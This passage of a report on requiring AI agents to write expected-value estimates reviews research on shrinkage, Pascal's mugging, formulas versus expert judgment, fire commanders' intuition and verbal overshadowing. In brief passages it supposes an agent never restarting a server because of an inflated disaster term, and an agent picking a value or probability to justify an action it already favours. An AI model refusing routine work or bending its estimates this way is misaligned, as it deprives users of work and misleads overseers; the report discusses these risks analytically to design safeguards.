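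Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls this solution "rather straightforward". A former GiveWell analyst disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), arguing that people choosing between charities rarely have the data to find m and s. The analyst accepts that the method may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precisely measured results. A company whose agents repair similar software every day could be in that position if it recorded how much time each repair saved. For an unusual task, the agent would have to guess both the estimate and the correction.

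### Taking estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, argued more broadly against relying on such calculations in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). In his example, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you also make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. A simple calculation favours research because it gives the guess as much weight as what you can see. Ranking options this way also gives people no reason to investigate a promising estimate that might turn out to be too high.

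Shrinkage answers this objection in principle, and Karnofsky uses the formula himself. But he thinks people can seldom apply it explicitly, because intuition draws on many past cases at once, while a formal version includes only what its author can name and justify. He grants that outsiders can check a formula more easily than an intuition, and that "going with one's gut" can be an excuse for believing what one likes. He still thinks that when the formula is very rough, the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in transparency.

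The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that this treats two questions as one: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. Ord thought the mistake was using raw figures, and that correctly adjusted ones would still be the right guide. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now heads Anthropic, defended Karnofsky. Amodei accepted expected value as a goal but argued that written calculations often mislead, partly because people seem to forget the caveats once the numbers are written down. Another commenter objected that charities may differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and that intuition often misses differences that large.

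Karnofsky's 2014 post separates two ways of using a calculation. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at every quantity, puts the guesses into a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person considers several viewpoints, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of any that seem unreliable. The post compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker might cut the estimated value of the space charity by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95%. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the imagined benefit is so large that the space charity still wins. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour and choose the vaccines.

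Karnofsky believes that cluster thinking produces better final choices, partly because expert opinion and common-sense rules often give some protection against unforeseen problems. But he finds sequence thinking better for discussion and for finding what one has overlooked. He wrote that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably helped more by making its staff examine and debate their views than by ranking charities.

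This supports a report-only requirement much more than a binding one, which would make the agent use sequence thinking even when its inputs were guesses. But Karnofsky admits that he finds it hard to explain how he weighs his different viewpoints, so a reviewer would struggle to find the mistake in a bad decision made this way. The two methods also give similar answers when a calculation is robust, as in some engineering problems. The case against a binding rule is therefore weakest for routine work with known costs.

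### Tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

Explicit expected-value calculation fails most visibly when a tiny probability is multiplied by a huge value. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the calculation favors paying if the threatened number of victims is large enough.

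An agent could reach a similar result without a mugger. Suppose it lists a one-in-a-million chance that restarting a server will destroy the company, and values the loss at ten billion minutes. This takes 10,000 minutes off the total, so the agent will never restart the server. A speculative benefit of the same size could lead it to take a reckless action. Such probabilities are rarely more than impressions. The Coverage Critic analyst describes putting the chance of a future technology at one in 10,000, changing it to one in 100 and settling on one in 1,000, three figures that would give very different totals.

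Cutting the estimate by a fixed percentage doesn't help, because a larger claim can always make up for the cut. Karnofsky's answer is that a larger claim usually comes with a larger possible error. Suppose the values of ordinary actions average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth X, with an error that also has a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage formula then gives:

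corrected value = X / (X² + 1)

The correction reduces a claim of 1 to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a larger threat from the mugger should count for less than a smaller one.

Ord objected that the normal distribution is wrong for such cases. It makes extreme values almost impossible, and under a distribution that made them more likely, the corrected value could keep rising with the claim. A utility function with a ceiling avoids the problem for gains, since a one-in-a-million chance can never add more than a millionth of the maximum. Losses need a floor as well, but any floor treats some disasters as equally bad. A developer may do better to cap how much any poorly supported line in an estimate can add to the total, and to handle the worst harms with firm prohibitions.

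### Who supplies the values

Clifton (2025) notes in *Whose expected value?* that, on the usual view, an action's expected value depends on somebody's beliefs, although people often talk about "the" expected value as if it were a fact about the world. It also depends on somebody's values. An employee who needs a program working by five o'clock might count a failed fix as a loss of 200 minutes, while the employer, whose customers also rely on the program, might count it as 20,000. A 97% chance of success lies between the thresholds these figures produce, so the agent should apply the fix if it uses the employee's figure and ask if it uses the employer's.

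Users know what they want and how urgent it is, but they can't price every possible side effect in advance, and they may not bear the losses from a failure. The company that deploys the agent knows its wages, its contracts and what past failures cost. It can also store the prices where the agent can't change them. But its prices may leave out harm to people who are neither its staff nor its customers.

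The developer of the underlying model cannot know what an hour of downtime costs a particular business. But it can set limits that protect outsiders in every deployment, and it can shape the model's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that developers write the desired attitude into the documents that describe how their models should behave.

Sometimes only the agent can put a value on an outcome that nobody foresaw. But if it already leans towards an action, it can choose a value that justifies it, just as it can adjust a probability. The deployer therefore seems best placed to set most of the values, within the developer's limits, and the record should mark any that the agent guessed. The agent can test whether a guess matters by repeating the calculation with a much higher figure. At a 99.7% chance of success, valuing a failure at 2,000 minutes favours applying the fix, while valuing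 it at 20,000 minutes favours asking. If the agent can't tell which figure is more accurate, a person should set the value before it acts.

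## Formula against judgment in human prediction

An expected-value requirement replaces an overall impression with a formula. Psychologists have tested the same substitution on people for about a century by comparing the predictions of parole boards, doctors and admissions committees with those of simple formulas. The formulas have usually predicted as well or better. These experiments cover only part of what an agent would have to do under the requirement, so they support making agents calculate less strongly than they may seem to.

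### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the question in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Someone who has a patient's test scores, life history and interview notes can turn them into a prediction in two ways. Mechanical combination applies a fixed formula, so two patients with identical records always get the same prediction. In holistic judgment, an expert combines the facts in their head. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains that, for a fair comparison, both methods must use the same data, and the formula must not get credit for chance patterns in the cases that researchers used to build it.

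Suppose a psychology department wants to predict how well two applicants will do in graduate school. It has three cues: a score on an entrance exam, an average grade from college, and a rating of how selective the college was. The cues have different units, so the department first converts each one into a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average applicant. It then adds them up:

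| Cue | Average | Standard deviation | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam | 650 | 50 | 750 (+2.0) | 680 (+0.6) |
| College grades | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 (−1.0) | 3.7 (+1.0) |
| Selectivity of college | 3 | 1 | 3 (0) | 4 (+1.0) |
| Sum of standard scores | | | +1.0 | +2.6 |

This formula ranks B first. B stays ahead if the exam counts double, but A moves ahead if it counts triple. A committee member impressed by A's 750 might in effect give the exam triple weight, then pay more attention to grades in the next file.

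*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports how well these three cues predicted later faculty ratings of 111 students at the University of Oregon. The ratings ran from 1, for students who dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with weights fitted to some of the students reached 0.38 on the others, and the equal-weight sum reached 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

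### What the reviews found

The earliest comparison of formula with judgment known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) dates from 1928. For each man who came up for parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, were favourable. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five (Recht, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2025). According to Grove and Meehl, prison psychiatrists predicted successes slightly better than the count did, but they were much worse at predicting failures and left many cases undecided.

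Meehl's book covered about 20 such studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same body of research, counted a difference only if it was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%.

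In about half of the studies, an organisation would have lost little accuracy by relying on its experts, although a formula usually costs less to run. The eight studies in which experts did better had no profession or subject in common, so they don't point to a field where judgment is reliably better. The experts' experience and training also made little difference to the results.

Extra information often failed to help the experts. In most of the 136 studies, they had all the facts used in the formula and more. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading an eight-page questionnaire, several test results and an interviewer's notes, and then meeting each student. A formula that used only an aptitude test and high-school grades was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

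A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared predictions by mental health practitioners with those made by statistical methods. In its strictest sample, which had 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of these comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the practitioner.

In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The figures are average correlations between prediction and outcome:

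| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires three applicants in ten, holistic judgment can lose a quarter of the improvement that its tests and interviews would otherwise bring. The formula's lead is less secure for some outcomes than for others. It disappeared for two of the five under the strictest correction for overfitting, and the experts' figure for other academic achievement comes from only 161 students.

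A formula can predict better than people and still predict poorly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe 743 parole cases in Pennsylvania in which interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with what parolees did over the next year. A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which still leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

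### Why crude formulas do well

Experts generally know which facts matter and whether each is a good or a bad sign, but they apply that knowledge unevenly. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed this with formulas that imitate experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Yet 86% of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

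Researchers call this method bootstrapping. An equation set out by Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, explains where the improvement comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the cues. G is the correlation between that sum and a sum that uses the judge's own weights. Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies those weights, and C is how well the judge's departures from them track what the best weighted sum misses. A formula that imitates the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

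For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The imitating formula therefore had an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency reduced the psychologist's own accuracy to 0.24, and departures from the usual weights added back about 0.05, giving a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg observed. The gain from these departures, which were the psychologist's hunches about particular patients, was smaller than the loss from inconsistency.

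Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies of this kind and found that the formulas generally beat the judges. The advantage was larger when the outcome was an objective fact, such as a bankruptcy, than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. They found no clear sign that it depended on the field or the judge's expertise. Results varied between studies. Formulas beat the executives and sales staff who forecast advertising sales for *Time* magazine by 0.07, but lost by 0.08 to managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed.

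Averaging several people's judgments also reduces inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, higher than that of the typical psychologist or the typical imitating formula. Goldberg found that a formula fitted to this average was no more accurate than the average itself.

Imitating an expert turns out not to be necessary. Dawes compared several kinds of "improper" formula, meaning one whose weights nobody has fitted to the outcome. For the random weights in this table, Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas for each problem, making sure only that every cue counted in the right direction:

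| Prediction and judges | Judges | Formulas imitating judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

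Random weights can work because different sums of the same cues give similar answers. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.93. Adding cues also combines several weak signals into a stronger one. The accuracy of an equal-weight sum of k standardised cues is:

accuracy = k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)s)

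Here r is the average correlation between a cue and the outcome, and s is the average correlation between one cue and another. Three cues with an r of 0.3 and an s of 0.2 have a combined accuracy of 0.9 / √4.2, or 0.44.

Fitted weights are better in principle, but with few past cases they partly reflect chance. By Dawes's rule of thumb, they need 15 to 20 past cases per cue to beat equal weights. A company with records of only 20 repairs would therefore predict repairs better by adding up three cues than by fitting weights to them. With enough data, fitted weights predict better. Across the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights did best and that plain sums of raw scores did less well.

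Sometimes a single well-chosen cue predicts better than most experts. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at financial ratios for 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, sorted 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

### Where experts keep up

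The main evidence on the other side comes from medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, examined 31 studies that tested diagnostic rules against doctors' judgment for 13 conditions. They recorded how many patients each method cleared of disease, and how many of the cleared patients had it. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the two methods missed similar shares of diagnoses, and in nine of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. In eight comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses, and it raised fewer false alarms in only two of those. In the remaining two comparisons the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms.

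Sanders and colleagues think different thresholds probably explain most of these differences. If a doctor orders tests whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 2%, and a rule recommends them only above 5%, the doctor will miss fewer heart attacks but test more healthy people, even if both sets of estimates are equally accurate. The better threshold depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an unnecessary test, which a count of correct diagnoses doesn't measure.

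Doctors may also have seen things that the formula's data left out. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which a specialist predicted the outcomes of intensive-care patients better than a scoring system did. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, so we can't tell whether the advantage came from better information or from a better way of combining it. A later version of the scoring system did better than doctors' judgment. An agent investigating a server fault is often in a position like the specialist's, because it may find a strange log entry that no existing formula uses.

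### How the scoring favours formulas

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition under Meehl's conditions: a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a score averaged over many cases. Suppose 100 repairs have identical records and 90 of them work. The best forecast for every repair is 90%, which earns a Brier score of 0.09. An expert who forecasts 100% for half of them and 80% for the other half, without being able to tell which will fail, scores 0.10. For any group of cases with identical records, the best forecast likewise depends on the group's success rate. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people agree how to score predictions, the score determines the best method.

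An expert can beat the formula by noticing a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Meehl agreed that a clinician may be right to ignore the table in such a case. But experts can also see exceptions where there are none, so Meehl wanted to count how often each expert was right when claiming one, and to ignore the experts who did worse than the table. A company could keep the same count for its agents by logging each time an agent departs from its calculation and whether it was right to.

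Recht's proof concerns the best possible formula, which nobody has in advance. A real formula has to estimate success rates from past cases, which may be too few, have gaps or leave out the features that matter. The empirical studies therefore add to the proof by showing that the formulas people actually built were usually good enough.

Success rates can also change after someone builds the formula. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring, because the qualities that jobs require have been stable and a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a sign of success becomes a sign of failure. Recht's warning seems more relevant to software agents, because a formula fitted to one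 model's repairs could be out of date when the company replaces the model a few months later.

Recht also objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits to the person in front of them that the score leaves out. Even with better data, forcing every decision into a multiple-choice format removes that discretion and can erode the expertise behind it. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Working out which repairs are possible is one such question, while predicting whether a given repair will work suits the multiple-choice format.

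### Combining an expert's small judgments

Formulas depend on people to choose the cues and often to measure them. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated several features of each sample and then the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula based on the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival, so the doctors had seen relevant information but failed to combine it well.

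The separate judgments that a formula combines can be quite vague. Grove and Meehl report a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, in which psychiatric staff predicted how well each patient would respond. A researcher also built a scale that added up 30 items from the patient's history and examination, some factual and others highly interpretive, using weights chosen from earlier literature. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's predictions influenced the later assessments of how patients had done, which would have given the staff an unfair advantage.

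Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, report two studies on combining human judgment with formulas. In one, formulas built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against formulas fitted to data. In the other, mechanically combining people's smaller judgments gave more accurate predictions than asking them for an overall prediction. Dana and Thomas conclude that frequency tables can't replace what clinicians know, but that the final decision should follow a fixed rule.

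The same approach can separate facts from values. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue about particular bullets. According to Dawes, two researchers instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet on three criteria: its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The top-rated bullet stopped attackers more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. A company could likewise set the value of each outcome in an expected-value estimate and leave the agent to judge its probability.

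### Stating a number and combining information

The experts whom formulas outperformed had usually written down numbers too. Goldberg's psychologists gave every patient a score, and Oregon's admissions committee rated every applicant. The studies compare ways of combining information and do not test whether experts decide better when they have to state their estimates.

An agent that writes "95%" for a repair has expressed a holistic judgment as a number. Multiplying that number by the 60 and 2,000 minutes in the earlier example makes only the last step mechanical. To get the benefit that Meehl's successors found, the agent would have to record separate cues, such as whether the tests pass, how many files the change affects and whether it has seen the same fault before. A formula based on past repairs would then turn those cues into a probability. This is closer to external calculation than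 to a written estimate, and the company would need records of past results.

Most of the evidence also concerns ranking. A correlation shows how well a method separates better candidates from worse ones, and critics complained to Dawes that it ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best from a group, and a good ranking is enough for that. But an agent deciding whether one repair is above a 99.5% threshold needs an accurate probability. An equal-weight sum such as +2.6 doesn't provide one until somebody has checked how often cases with that score succeed.

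The research on people bears more directly on whether an agent should be free to overrule a calculation. Dawes and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a formula's answer and could then try to improve on it. In the few settings tested, they did worse than the formula. In one experiment, people judged which of two baseball players had won an annual award, knowing that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Those who knew baseball well relied on this rule less than those who didn't, and got fewer answers right. Both groups would have done better by following it every time. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* records a similar tendency among college counsellors, though weak predictors who used the formula's table caught up with the good ones.

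These results support binding an agent to a formula with a proven record, but not to a calculation whose main input is the agent's own untested guess.

It is also unclear whether a language model resembles the human experts in these studies. Meehl defined a mechanical rule as any step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, which would include a language model. But nobody can read off how much weight a model gives to each cue, and Andrews and Sarkar found that an irrelevant remark in the prompt made one model's probabilities less coherent, much as distractions make human judges inconsistent. Combining smaller judgments may also help models less than it helps people. In Potash's tests, a total calculated from a model's own partial estimates was more accurate than its direct answer in fewer than half of cases. Those totals were calculated using only the rules of probability, so any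 bias in the partial estimates carried over into them. A formula fitted to past outcomes could correct such a bias if the bias were steady enough to measure.

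## When experts judge well without calculating

Most of the people in the studies of formulas made predictions from files and test scores. Other psychologists studied experts at work, such as fire commanders and intensive-care nurses, who often act within seconds and seldom compare options. If these experts judge well, a well-practised AI agent might too, and requiring it to write out a calculation could waste time or lead to worse choices.

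### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The researchers then identified 156 moments in these accounts when the officer could have acted in more than one way.

At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that usually goes with it. Officers compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, although the researchers had expected those in a hurry to narrow the list to two. Textbook decision analysis would have the officer list the options, score each one and choose the highest total, much as an expected-value requirement would have an agent do. The officers made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute,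 and many did not feel they had made a decision because no alternative had occurred to them.

Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation from cues such as the colour of the smoke.
2. This brings to mind a usual action, along with expectations about what should happen next.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action.
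4. If it works in imagination, the commander goes ahead. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander tries the next action that comes to mind.

In one incident, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down, barely conscious, on the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning the woman over would have endangered both her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and the commander could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which the crew could fasten from behind. The commander considered all four ideas in under a minute.

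The belt was too big. The woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better. Fire crews no longer used ropes for rescues, so the commander hadn't thought of it. A written calculation would not have helped, because its list of options would have left out the rope too.

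Recognition can also warn an expert that something is wrong. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. The officer didn't know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was actually in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think the cues didn't fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire. An agent that had to state the probabilities of possible outcomes before ordering a retreat might have had no reason to include a floor collapse.

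The commanders deliberated more when they lacked experience. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. The commanders there weighed alternatives in 8 of 22 decisions, usually as a group, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents.

These interviews show how officers believed they had decided, but not how good the decisions were, which Klein and colleagues did not set out to measure. They did come across some errors. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995), a talk to wildland firefighters, presents the model as a description of what people do, which can help explain bad decisions as well as good ones. The interviewers looked for signs of deliberate comparison before asking about anything else, so their questions probably didn't create the main result.

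An agent also has less reason than a fire commander to skip the calculation for the sake of speed. Klein and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which training in formal methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but not when they were rushed. A language model can write a short estimate in seconds, so it will often have enough time.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, expected to disagree about many things with Gary Klein, who spent much of his showing how well it can work, and Klein expected the same, but they agreed about most things when they compared their views. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, no more mysterious than noticing that a friend looks tired. It deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough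 for the available cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had enough practice to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), add that the practice has to come with immediate and accurate feedback.

Chess meets both conditions. Strong players can glance at a position from a real game and remember it far better than beginners, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are in random positions. Their skill depends on patterns that recur in real games.

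Some nurses who care for premature and sick newborns can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. When researchers first asked how, the nurses couldn't explain. The researchers then asked about particular cases and identified the cues the nurses were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned the cues into a training programme. The nurses had judged well before anyone could write down their reasons, so a rule that let them act only on reasons they could state would have stopped them from using what they knew.

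A stock trader with the same number of years of practice deserves less trust, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Experts on world politics face a similar problem. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, they were no better at long-term forecasts than people who read newspapers. But an environment can be regular without being fully predictable. Good poker players learn to recognise favourable bets, even though they still lose many hands.

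Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so spread the disease and made every hunch seem correct.

In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges. Experts from several professions in the second group also lost to formulas in the studies that followed Meehl's, so those defeats are weaker evidence against intuition in work that offers regular cues and good feedback.

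Klein and colleagues' research on fire commanders doesn't show that intuition would beat a formula, because they didn't test the commanders against one. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers like Klein compare experts with the best people in the same field, while researchers in Meehl's tradition compare them with a formula. An experienced clinician can be better than every novice and still predict less accurately than a weighted sum.

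The same person can also be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors may be good at judging concrete figures such as unpaid invoices but bad at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than they predict hail. A job title or an overall record of success is therefore weak evidence about whether to trust a particular judgment.

### Confidence and years of experience

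People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time.

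People's confidence tends to depend on how well their evidence fits together rather than how good it is. Several weak signs that repeat the same information can make a person very sure. An AI agent may make the same mistake by treating three log files that contain copies of one faulty error message as independent confirmations.

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians. Clinicians' confidence was only a weak guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.15, so differences in confidence accounted for about 2% of the variance in accuracy.

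Experience is hardly a better guide. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 mental health clinicians and found that those with more training or experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time, where 50% means no advantage. *Experience in Clinical Judgment*, a 2014 conference talk, covered later research on 6,685 clinicians and reported a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which raises the 53% to about 55%.

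Studies in other branches of medicine give similar reasons for caution. *The Power of Heuristics in Predicting Fracture Nonunion* (2025) tested clinicians' predictions of which broken bones would fail to heal, and found no significant correlation between accuracy and years of experience. When clinicians changed their ratings after learning how an operation had gone, the new ratings were as likely to be less accurate as more accurate. *Systematic review* (2005), which examined experience and the quality of health care, began from evidence that doctors with more years in practice may provide worse care.

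Kahneman and Klein's conditions plausibly explain this. A psychologist may make thousands of diagnoses over a long career but get little feedback on which were wrong.

### When describing a judgment makes it worse

Some experiments suggest that asking people for a written account can make their judgment worse. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while the rest did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described the robber were later less likely to pick the right face from a line-up. They called this effect verbal overshadowing.

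The original samples were small, and later studies often found weaker effects. So Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories that had all committed to the same plan in advance. Participants watched the 44-second video and spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. They also did 20 minutes of crosswords, then tried to find the robber among eight faces.

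The organisers accidentally put the crossword after the description in the first round, when they had meant to put it before. They ran a second round in the intended order, and the mistake turned out to be informative:

| When people described the robber | Drop in correct choices, original study | Drop in correct choices, replication | Laboratories in replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | 22 points | 4 points | 31 |
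| After a delay, just before the line-up | 25 points | 16 points | 22 |

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1 to 7 points in the first round and 12 to 20 points in the second. All 22 laboratories in the second round found a drop. An agent that writes its estimate immediately before acting is closer to the timing used in the second round.

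Describing the robber may have made people more cautious rather than damaged their memory. Among those who failed to pick the robber, people who had written a description were more likely to say that the robber wasn't there and less likely to pick an innocent person. Since the robber was in every line-up, caution could only lower the score, but in a real investigation it could also prevent false accusations. An agent that became more cautious after writing an estimate would likewise ask more needless questions but make fewer reckless changes.

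Giving reasons can also change what people prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some gave reasons, and others rated every feature of every course, much like filling in a decision table. Both exercises moved students away from expert opinion.

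JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the experiment, gives the researchers' explanation that looking for reasons draws attention to features that are easy to notice but matter little. If you have to explain why you like a jam, you may talk about its lumps because they are easier to describe than its flavour. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that when giving reasons changes an attitude, the new attitude could be better informed. The evidence is also weaker than it is for faces, because the jam study was small and experts' ratings are a questionable standard for what a student ought to enjoy.

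Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment with doctors that is closer to the choice facing a company with AI agents. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before the photograph, presumably because the list pointed out things they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether they saw it alone or before the photograph. They already knew where to look, and the list gave as much space to details that did not matter as to those that did.

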